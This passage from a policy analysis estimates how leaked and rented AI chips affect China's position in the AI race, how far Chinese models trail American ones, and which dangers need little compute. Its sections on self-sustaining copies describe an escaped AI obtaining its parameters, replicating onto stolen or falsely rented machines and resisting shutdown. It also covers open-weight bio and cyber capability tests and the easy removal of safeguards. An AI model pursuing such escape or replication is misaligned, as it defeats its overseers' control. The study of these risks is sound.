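To hold its share, then, the leak would have had to gain about 2.4 million H100e during 2026 and would have to gain more than 6 million during 2027. It has not kept up so far, as estimates for late 2026 put it close to its level a year earlier. Even the Institute for Progress's forecast of 2.8 million rented H100e by the end of 2027, made before the November rule, is far below 10 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's custom chips, shipped 2 million H100e in one quarter of 2026. That is about three times Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled through 2025.

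Keeping up with the frontier developers is harder still, because their compute is growing faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, a larger share than a year earlier. The five leading developers together probably used less than half, so they can keep expanding by taking compute from other uses. OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year and Anthropic's quadrupling (You). A Chinese developer whose rented cluster doubled every year would fall further behind both.

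Old chips fall behind even faster at running models than at training them. According to Li, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, nearly twice as fast as their 8-bit computing power. Newer chips have better memory and faster connections, so H100s smuggled in 2024 are falling further behind than one would expect from their H100e rating.

A shrinking share matters less if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, because better methods let the same chips produce a more capable model every year. The comparison with the frontier is good evidence that a developer relying on leaked chips won't be the first to build a new kind of system, but much weaker evidence that it will never build one.

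### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Epoch AI finds that since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. This seems to contradict the argument above, because if compute were decisive and China had so little of it, its models should be years behind.

That comparison uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. The lag is roughly the time between an American model reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI reports that the top score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out. At that rate, a seven-month lag equals about eight points.

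In 2026 the gap looked even smaller, at least in months. Since January the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, ranked third on an independent index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

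But the gap between open and closed models in 2026 was also eight points. The frontier rose from about 152 in December 2025 (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) to 174 in November 2026 (Claude Fable 5.2), a pace of 24 points a year. At that pace, a four-month lag equals eight points, the same gap that a seven-month lag used to represent. The two lags cover different groups of models, so the comparison is loose, but the shorter lag is not good evidence that Chinese models have become any closer in capability.

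Even so, the gap in capability is much smaller than the gap in compute. DePue's estimate for DeepSeek's V4-Pro implies a final training run of 1 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 25 to 50 times less than Grok 4 used nine months earlier. If V4-Pro was about seven months behind the frontier, DeepSeek trained a model of roughly Grok 4's generation with a few percent of the compute.

Part of the explanation is algorithmic progress, meaning better designs, data and training methods that reduce the compute needed for a given result. Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed had halved about every eight months since 2012. At that rate, nine months of progress would let V4-Pro be trained with a little under half the compute of Grok 4. Progress may be faster now, and DeepSeek's engineers are unusually good at saving compute,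 but a factor of two leaves most of the difference unexplained.

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, probably accounts for some of the rest. In the *DeepSeek-R1* paper (2025), DeepSeek compared two ways of training an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition after reinforcement learning alone, and 73% when it was instead trained on about 800,000 examples prepared with the larger R1 model. Distillation let the smaller model benefit from the compute used for R1 without repeating that computation.

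A Chinese developer can do the same with an American model that the public can use. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting millions of Claude's answers through fraudulent accounts. It is unclear how much this improved their models, since answers alone do not reveal a model's parameters or how its developer trained it. Chinese models may also look closer to American ones than they are because their developers tune them to do well on benchmarks, which takes far less compute than improving them at everything.

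Distillation only works when someone else has already built a better model and lets people use it. It can therefore shorten the time between the first dangerous system and the second, but can't produce the first. If American developers kept their best models to themselves, Chinese developers would lose this source of training data, though they could still learn from anything already released.

Algorithmic progress does not have that limit, and it means that a shortage of chips delays a developer rather than stopping it. Suppose that in December 2026 it takes 5 × 10^27 FLOP to train a system capable of escaping control, and that the requirement halves every eight months. All 660,000 smuggled H100e, if anyone could pool them, would be enough after about ten months. The rented cluster of 90,000 would be enough after two years and nine months, and 33,000 H100e after a little under four years.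 These delays are probably overestimates, because they leave out distillation and any growth in the leak. But they assume that the Chinese developer could discover or copy the better methods as quickly as everyone else.

Without the leaks, a developer with 17,000 H100e of Chinese chips, about what Meituan's cluster may have amounted to, would wait around four and a half years. Access to the rented cluster shortens that wait by nearly two years. On this route, leaked compute makes the most difference to how soon a second country can build its own such system, and that difference is substantial. It has little effect on who builds the first one.

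### What unreleased models do to the gap

The index can score only models that outsiders can test. American developers train on their newest models internally for some time before releasing them, if they release them at all. If an American company holds a model back for three months and a Chinese company releases its own immediately, a published lag of seven months means the real lag is ten months.

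Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that much of the recent acceleration isn't visible in public models. He says the results from Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the results from its internal models don't fit that explanation. Including the internal models raises the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. He also relays the forecaster Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies get more out of the same model than ordinary customers can, because they run it with vastly more compute.

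Chinese developers have unreleased models too, which partly offsets the bias. But they have more reason to publish quickly, because smaller developers attract users and attention through open-weight releases. The true gap is therefore probably larger than the published one, though nobody outside the companies can say by how many months.

### Whether AI research by AI makes a compute lead worth more

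A developer with a lead in compute could use its models to speed up research on the next ones. The best evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models and companies, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing.

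Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main measurement, on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

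*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR suggested two possible reasons for the 1.4 figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

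If only the leader speeds up, a lag measured in months can understate how fast the gap is growing. Suppose a Chinese developer starts seven months behind and continues at the old pace, while an American one moves twice as fast. After a year, the American developer has made two years' worth of progress at the old pace and the Chinese one has made one, so the gap has grown from seven months of old-pace progress to 19. But the American developer passed its rival's current level nine and a half months earlier, so the published lag would rise by only two and a half months.

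It is less certain that such an advantage comes from compute. AI systems that do research need chips to run on and more chips for their experiments, so a developer with ten times the compute can run about ten times as many AI researchers and experiments. But the acceleration METR measured did not depend on training compute growing faster than before, and good research can reduce the compute a model needs. A Chinese developer with capable AI researchers might make up for some of its chip shortage that way. Those researchers would have to be its own models, which are months behind, or American models that it can rent.

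The answer depends on whether experiments or ideas limit progress. If experiments do, OpenAI's 900,000 H100e for research at the end of 2025 gave it a large advantage over all Chinese developers combined, whose training pool Corvino estimated at 128,000. If ideas do, AIs doing research on a modest number of chips could narrow the gap. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of progress, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. Most of what outsiders know about AI research suggests that experiments matter a great deal, since developers with plenty of talent still use most of their research compute for them. A compute lead therefore probably becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research.

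The effect could be large and come soon. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material. If she is even roughly right, the first superintelligence will exist before a developer with 90,000 rented H100e can catch up, since catching up would take two years and nine months.

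Faster research would also change the best use of leaked chips. Scattered smuggled chips are nearly useless for one giant training run, but they could run copies of an AI researcher and the small experiments those copies design, because each copy and each experiment can run separately.

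## Dangers that need far less compute than frontier training

Several routes to catastrophe do not require anyone to train a frontier model. For example, a terrorist might use an existing model to help make a pandemic pathogen, or an AI might copy itself onto machines its developer doesn't control. Most of these routes need no more compute than people can get legally, because the model has already been trained, so stopping every leak would not block them.

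Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with enough memory to hold them can run it. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI intros two open-weight language models that can run on consumer GPUs*, and an H100 has that much. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an American open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. At one byte each, the parameters take up about 500 gigabytes, which fits in a server with eight H100s. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Yotta Labs (2026). That is too much for one such server, but four would hold it and leave memory free for running the model. The table gives the cost of renting the hardware at $1.95 per H100 per hour.

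| Job | Hardware | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Run gpt-oss-120b | 1 H100 | $47 a day |
| Run Beam | 8 H100s | $370 a day |
| Run Kimi K3 | 32 H100s | $1,500 a day |
| Train a biological model the size of Evo 2 | 720 H100s for 90 days | $3 million in total |

Adapting an open-weight model takes little compute too. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and Beam uses only 23.4 billion of its parameters for each token. Further training on a billion tokens would therefore take about 1.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or half a day on eight H100s. Updating every parameter would need more memory than one server has, but common methods leave most of them fixed.

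In most countries, people can lawfully buy or rent this much hardware. In China, they can use H20s or Huawei chips. The amount needed also keeps falling. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has dropped by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

### Engineered pandemics

Some AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and can propose new ones. Evo 2 is among the largest. Its developers trained it on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, and BioAtlas' *Genome-scale generative biology* (2026) gives its size as 40 billion parameters. The training compute was therefore roughly

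6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Grok 4 took more than 200 times as much training compute as Evo 2, a DNA model. Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which the company says it trained on Chinese chips, took more than four times as much as Evo 2. ESM3, a large protein language model, took about 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the top protein language models use about ten times the training compute of the top specialised protein models, such as AlphaFold, so a specialised model might need about 30 H100s for 90 days.

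Nobody has to repeat Evo 2's training run to use the model, because its developers published the parameters, code and training data, as they explain in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. A sequence that a model scores as plausible may still not work in a living cell, so these tools probably help people with a laboratory and the skill to test designs more than they help novices.

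A novice would rely more on a general language model. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models on practical laboratory problems involving human pathogens, and they scored between 48% and 61%. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reports that a score of 31% is above the median for expert biologists answering questions in their own areas. One of the 13 models, gpt-oss-120b, can run on a single H100 and outscores the typical expert on this test. Safeguards varied a lot, and in another test ten of the 13 models refused at most 36% of the high-risk biology requests they should have refused.

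Language models seem to help novices a great deal with computer-based biology problems, though good answers do not necessarily turn a novice into a capable biologist. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

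The benefit was much smaller in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core tasks, which stood in for making a virus, compared with 6.6% of the other group. Pooling results across tasks gave an improvement of about 1.4 times, but the uncertainty interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may not have helped at all.

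This result has since become less reassuring. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the participants' chats and notebooks for one of the tasks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the language-model group as choosing the right materials, but only 12 of them finished, so a lack of manual skill looked like the main obstacle. However, only 29 had used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice, and the paper found that 2026 models no longer make several of the most damaging mistakes. The 29 may have been more capable than the rest, though, so better advice would not necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%.

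The newest trial used 2026 models but involved no laboratory work. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific education five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. The company concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it had no control group working without AI. If many people tried, the rare person who made substantial progress would also matter more than the median participant.

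How much these models help a would-be attacker is therefore still uncertain. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks that researchers think are most relevant to real risk. But the uncertainty is about the quality of the models' advice and the attacker's laboratory skills, not compute, because four servers are enough to run the models.

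### Cyberattacks

AI agents can now carry out long attacks on simulated networks, and each attempt costs little. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token attempt at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

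GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the attack on average. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. If a Kimi K3 attempt costs $85, each success would cost an attacker about $850, but one success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate the success rate with confidence.

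The $850 result does not show that an attack on a real power grid would cost that little. The agents started with access to the simulated network, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. UK AISI and CAISI also asked models to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never got its own code to run on the target in 41 tries, while the most capable models did so in about 20.

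A richer attacker can spend more on each target, but with diminishing returns. AISI found in separate tests that the success rate rises by about the same amount each time the token budget doubles. Ten doublings would raise the cost of an $85 attempt to about $87,000, enough to rent about 60 H100s for a month. A state or many criminal groups could easily afford that. If the attack still fails, the obstacle is probably the model's ability, not the number of chips.

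### Copies that sustain themselves

An AI that escaped its developer's control might try to survive by running copies of itself on rented or stolen chips. According to AISI, it would have to get hold of its own parameters, install them on other machines and obtain money or compute. AISI built a set of tests called RepliBench to measure these abilities.

The hardware cost is modest. A copy the size of Kimi K3 would need 32 H100s, which cost about $1,500 a day. Those chips could serve around 300 agents at once, so each agent would have to earn only about $5 a day. A stolen frontier model might be larger, and one with 5 terabytes of parameters would need about ten H100 servers, costing nearly $3,800 a day. It is much harder to judge whether an AI could earn this much without being caught than whether it could find the chips.

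An AI could avoid paying for compute by stealing it. Researchers at Palisade tested whether agents could break into other machines and copy a model onto them. They then extrapolated to a theoretical maximum of 13,000 replicas in 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Live in the Future. This figure is not a forecast, because the researchers had told the agents to replicate and had given them vulnerable targets with suitable chips. A real escaped AI would have to find such machines itself and avoid detection.

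Even the theoretical maximum doesn't depend on leaked compute. If each replica occupied eight H100s, 13,000 replicas would need 104,000 chips, or about 0.2% of the 52 million H100 equivalents that the world may have at the end of 2026. Nearly all of that compute belongs to lawful owners outside China. An escaped AI could rent a few servers under a false name in any country that the controls don't cover. To cause a catastrophe, a handful of copies would have to multiply greatly or use one of the other routes, such as cyberattack.

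### Military use

Chinese military and state-linked buyers can do useful work with very few chips. One state institute in C4ADS's procurement records ordered four A100s, which together provide little more compute than one H100. That is enough to test an image-recognition system or adapt a small language model. No plausible improvement in enforcement would stop purchases of this size while hundreds of thousands of restricted chips remain in China.

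Grey-market vendors also handle much bigger orders. According to Epoch AI, one vendor told the *New York Times* that companies bought 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Two thousand H100s would hold about 60 copies of Kimi K3, enough for a sizeable team of analysts or weapons designers.

A system that processed intelligence for an entire military might take tens of thousands of chips. Not counting leaks, China had about 1.36 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 1% of that is 13,600. The government could assign that much to the armed forces if it considered the work important. Leaked chips let it take fewer from Chinese companies, which is a real military benefit but probably not a decisive one.

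The number of chips a military system uses is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A model that advises commanders on whether an incoming missile is nuclear could run on a single server. The risk depends on how much the commanders trust the model and how much time they have to check its answer.

### What 290,000 H100e could run at once

Leaked compute matters more if the danger comes from running a very large number of AIs. A cautious starting figure is 290,000 H100e, the low end of Epoch AI's range for smuggling through 2025. If those were all H100s in suitable clusters, they could hold the following numbers of copies of an AI.

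| Model | H100s per copy | Copies on 290,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 | 290,000 |
| Beam | 8 | 36,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 32 | 9,000 |

Each copy can work on many tasks at the same time, because the chips process tokens for different tasks together. The number of agents is therefore much larger than the number of copies. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token and performs about two operations with each, or 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Chips reach a much lower share of their peak speed when generating text than in training. At 10%, the total output would be

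290,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.1 ÷ (2.1 × 10^11) ≈ 1.4 × 10^8 tokens per second.

If each agent writes 50 tokens a second, that supports about 2.8 million agents. The number could be several times lower if the agents keep long documents in memory, and it would be higher with newer chips. The chips would also have to run around the clock. They would supply somewhat more compute than ChinaTalk estimates all of China's AI services need.

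Several million agents could do harm that a few hundred could not. Extra compute brings diminishing returns against a single network, but roughly proportional returns when an attacker spreads it over many. The same 290,000 H100s could generate enough tokens for about 100,000 attempts a day at a test like The Last Ones. Most real networks are better defended than the one in that test, but even a low success rate could produce more break-ins than security teams could handle at once. An attacker could buy the same number of attempts from a commercial provider for several million dollars a day, but the provider might notice.

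A government could also use the agents to control its own population. Divided among 1.4 billion people, their daily output is about 8,500 tokens per person, enough to write a long daily report on everyone. Until now, surveillance states have needed large numbers of people to read what they collect, and some of those people have refused orders or leaked information. Replacing them with AI could make a dictatorship much harder to remove. Whether this counts as a catastrophe depends partly on how permanent the dictatorship would be, but this is the clearest case where running many copies is dangerous even if none is especially capable.

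The number of copies also matters if the agents stop obeying. Operators could shut down a few servers quickly, but shutting down millions of agents that run banks, factories or public services would take longer and would itself do damage.

It is less clear that leaks determine whether any of this happens. A terrorist group couldn't run 290,000 H100s, which would draw about 300 megawatts. The Chinese government could, but it has more than four times that much compute without the leaks, much of it well suited to running models. To deploy AI on this scale with lawful chips, it would have to displace commercial users. Leaked compute makes mass deployment easier and allows more of it. An extra 290,000 H100e would allow roughly a fifth more. That could make some difference, for instance in a cyber conflict where both sides use all the chips they have.

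Leaks could determine whether other embargoed countries can run millions of agents. Russia and Iran have nothing comparable to Huawei's chip production, so they might need smuggled or rented chips unless China supplied them. However, the estimates of hundreds of thousands of smuggled H100e apply only to China. A much smaller leak would still be enough for the dangers that need only a few servers.

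### Whether stopping the leaks would delay open-weight models

Defenders of chip controls can reply that leaked compute matters earlier, when a model is being developed. An attacker needs only a few servers to run Kimi K3, but Moonshot needed far more compute to develop it, some of it apparently leaked. If stopping the leaks had delayed Kimi K3, it would also have delayed anyone who wants to misuse it. AISI describes the time between a closed model and an equally capable open one as preparation time for cyber defenders, and finds that this gap was six to ten months in 2025 and is now four to seven.

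If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer that loses half its compute falls eight months behind. Leaks may account for about two-thirds of China's training capacity, and by this rough estimate, losing that much would set China back about 13 months.

Chinese developers would probably do better than that, because they could cut other uses of compute before cutting their most important training runs. Those runs are fairly small, and LongCat 2.0 suggests that Chinese chips can handle one, though switching to them would also take some time. A delay of a few months to a year seems plausible.

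Stopping every compute leak tomorrow would affect only models that developers haven't released yet. It would not reduce the existing biological and cyber risks, because Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro are already public and nobody can recall the copies. Users can also remove many of the safeguards. AISI points out that refusal training is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the parameters.

Attackers could also switch to American open-weight models, whose developers have no trouble getting chips. Reflection AI used 10,500 of Nvidia's GB300s, equivalent to about 26,500 H100s, for four weeks of reinforcement learning on its model Beam. The company describes Beam as competitive with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out five months earlier. Beam's score of 61% on the human pathogen test was the highest of the 13 models, though only one percentage point separated the top five. If Chinese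 developers had released nothing in 2026, someone looking for help with pathogens would still have had a model about as knowledgeable by November. Chinese models seem to be ahead in cyberattack, so their absence would have mattered more there, perhaps delaying attackers by five months or somewhat longer.

However, American companies might have been more cautious without Chinese competition. Reflection AI judged Beam safe to publish partly because it added little to the danger from existing open-weight models, and its virus-planning trial compared Beam with Kimi K3. Beam would have faced a stricter standard in the same test if Kimi K3 had not been available. Delaying Chinese models could therefore delay some American ones too, but only if American companies keep making such comparisons and act on the results.

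Five extra months would roughly double the time cyber defenders now have. Software companies could use closed models to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had models as good. The extra time would help less against pandemics, because developing vaccines, stockpiling protective equipment and getting DNA suppliers everywhere to screen their orders can take years.

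## Whether leaks defeat attempts to slow the race

Leaked compute probably won't produce the first dangerous system, but it could still make it harder for anyone to slow down. The leading country might slow down by itself and use its lead for safety work, but this works only until a rival catches up, and leaked chips help the rival do that sooner. Rivals could instead agree on limits that bind all of them. Whether inspectors can find the leaked chips would then matter more than how many there are, because a small hidden stock may be enough to break the limits.

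### How many months the leaks save a follower

Suppose that leaks multiply a follower's compute by k, and that its effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. Effective compute takes better methods into account, so a method that halves the chips needed for some result counts as a doubling. Without leaks, the follower would reach the same level later, through growth alone. The leaks save it the time this growth would have taken:

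time saved in years = ln k ÷ ln g

ChinaTalk's estimates imply that the leaks raise China's compute from 1.36 million H100e to 2.84 million, a factor of about 2.1. The compute used in frontier training runs has grown at least fourfold a year. If it grows fourfold, the leaks save China about six months. But this ignores improvements in methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a historical trend in which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Combining the two trends gives twelvefold annual growth in effective compute, which cuts the saving to about three and a half months.

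| Leaks counted | k | Months saved if g = 4 | Months saved if g = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled and rented chips | 2.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| Smuggled chips only | 1.33 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Smuggled and rented chips, counting only training capacity | 3 | 9.5 | 5.3 |

Strictly, g should be the follower's own growth rate, and China's compute is growing more slowly than the largest American training runs. The Institute for Progress expected China's compute to rise from 4.6 million H100e in October 2026 to 8.8 million at the end of 2027, or about 1.7-fold a year. If methods also improve threefold a year, g is about 5 and the saving is about five and a half months.

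The formula also assumes that Chinese developers could not have replaced the leaked chips. But they would have bought more from Huawei and moved some of their remaining compute from other uses to training, so the saving is probably smaller than the formula gives. On the other hand, if leaked chips supply two-thirds of China's training capacity, k is 3, as in the table's last row. The earlier estimate of 13 months for open-weight models also used that share but held China's stock of chips fixed.

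Even with the leaks, Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months on average. Adding back the 3.5 to 6 months attributed to the leaks would make the lag 10.5 to 13 months. By this estimate, the leaks have reduced the lead the United States might otherwise have had by between a third and a half.

### How long a leader could stop

A lag of seven months doesn't mean that the leader can stop for only seven months. A follower makes some of its progress by copying the leader, and there is less to copy once the leader stops. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this by giving the follower two sources of progress. Its own research moves it forward at speed a, and copying closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G when the leader halts, and a stays constant, the follower catches up after

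T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months.

In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. The 12 months is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calculated from it that copying accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. If the follower did all its own research, it would catch up in six months, or in 4.4 months if it also had as much compute as the leader.

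Leaks matter less in Gan's model than in the simple formula. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so dividing the follower's compute by 2.1 would slow its own research by about 31%. In Gan's simulation, a 25% cut in the follower's research speed lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, so stopping all leaks might add about two months. Halving the rate of copying adds almost three months. If most of China's progress comes from copying, American developers could gain more time by protecting their methods than by stopping every smuggled or rented chip. Gan doesn't estimate how feasible either would be.

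A leader could also slow down without stopping. Gan shows that the follower never overtakes a leader that moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In the example, that research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed when the two are equally capable. The leader could therefore stay ahead while moving very slowly for a long time, but its lead would shrink, leaving less time for a complete halt later. Leaks raise the minimum safe speed because they speed up the follower's research.

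Whether leaks defeat a slowdown by the United States alone depends on how long the safety work takes. By the simple formula, leaks change the outcome only when the work takes between about 7 and 13 months. In Gan's model, the range is about 12 to 14 months. A developer that needs three months to test and repair a model has enough time despite the leaks, while China would overtake one that needs ten years even without them. Critics of unilateral restraint argue that leaks make it futile because China would use American chips to catch up. Scher and colleagues are also pessimistic, and think a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months.

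A few months could still be valuable. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, and a 13.5-month pause reduces it to 24%. These figures depend heavily on the scenario's assumption of a 75% chance of catastrophe if the leader develops at full speed. Assuming a much lower risk would make the expected benefit much smaller.

### Why rented chips are easier to live with

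Rented chips account for about 60% of the time that leaks save Chinese developers. Smuggled chips alone would save them only 1.4 to 2.5 months. The United States may be able to cut off rentals whenever it chooses. If it did so on the day its own developers slowed down, Chinese developers would keep the models they had already trained but would lose much of the compute for the next ones.

Tan, writing before the November 2026 rule on remote access, says Washington can use this power only once. If it does so early, it gains a little time but has nothing left to threaten later. China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its export controls to majority-owned Chinese subsidiaries in 2025, China imposed sweeping restrictions on rare earths, and both sides then backed down under a one-year truce. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American defence companies need.

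A country whose companies rent out chips can also learn something about the people who use them. American law lets the government collect intelligence on foreigners abroad from American cloud providers, and Tan notes that providers are technically able to monitor workloads, although they generally say they don't. This information would help a country leading the race decide how long it could safely slow down. It is unclear how much the country could learn, since many of the data centres belong to companies outside the United States.

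Nobody abroad can switch off a smuggled chip in China, and its sales record usually ends with a front company. An agreement to limit AI development would make this difference between smuggled and rented chips even more important. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, foreigners could still rent chips in participating countries, but inspectors would monitor how the chips were used. A rented cluster in Malaysia would have to be declared like any other, but inspectors would have to find a smuggled cluster in China before they could monitor it.

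Restricting rentals too early therefore risks driving customers to smugglers, whose compute inspectors couldn't count as they could rented compute. Such a rule could reduce China's total compute and still make it harder to verify any agreement Washington might later want.

### An agreement that a few hundred chips could break

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement would begin with the United States and China and expand to include as many countries as possible. It sets four numerical limits:

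| What the agreement covers | Limit | H100e needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model: banned above | 10^24 FLOP | 325 |
| Further training of an existing model: banned above | 10^23 FLOP | 33 |
| Training a new model: inspectors must approve it above | 10^22 FLOP | 3 |
| Group of chips: owners must declare it above | 16 H100e | – |

The right-hand column assumes 16-bit training at 40% utilisation. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at 50%, which they describe as realistic but optimistic. On their assumptions, about 130 H100e would reach the compute threshold for the ban on new models in 90 days. They chose the 16-chip limit because a group that small would need two years to reach it.

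The ban's limit of 10^24 FLOP is deliberately strict. DeepSeek trained V3 with about three times that much compute, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded the limit in mid-2025. The limit is meant to be well below any dangerous level and to leave a margin for better methods. If methods improve threefold a year, then after two years a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be as capable as one that previously needed 9 × 10^24 FLOP. To prevent such gains, the agreement would also restrict research into better methods.

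Smuggling is a serious problem for limits this low. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e have been smuggled, about 2,000 times the 325 needed to reach the limit in 90 days. One percent of the smuggled stock, 6,600 H100e, could supply 2 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, which is 20 times the limit and about as much as DeepSeek probably used for V4-Pro's final training run. Limits on further training may be even harder to enforce, because anyone can already download Kimi K3 and improve it. Reaching this limit takes 33 H100e, about as many as are needed just to run Kimi K3.

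Other proposals set much higher limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^25 FLOP. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* would allow runs up to 10^27 FLOP.

| Proposal | Limit on one training run | H100e needed in 90 days | Share of the smuggled stock |
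|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 325 | 0.05% |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 3,250 | 0.5% |
| Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 325,000 | 49% |

To break the highest limit, 10^27 FLOP, in 90 days, buyers of smuggled chips would have to combine half of all the chips smuggled, which is close to impossible. But that limit allows models trained with twice as much compute as Grok 4, and better methods would make the permitted models more capable every year. Negotiators therefore have to choose between a limit that leaked chips can easily break and one that may permit dangerous systems. Aguirre and Miotti try to avoid this choice by also limiting how fast a cluster can compute. Miotti's limit of 10^19 FLOP per second is the speed of about 10,000 H100s at 16 bits. At 40% utilisation, a single legal cluster would need about eight years to use its full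 allowance of training compute.

### Finding undeclared data centres

An agreement with low limits could still work if inspectors found the hidden chips. Large data centres are easy to find because they use a lot of power and need cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten examine how these signs weaken as a site gets smaller. The table adds what each size of site could train in 90 days.

| Chips at the site | Power | What an outsider could see | FLOP in 90 days |
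|---|---|---|---|
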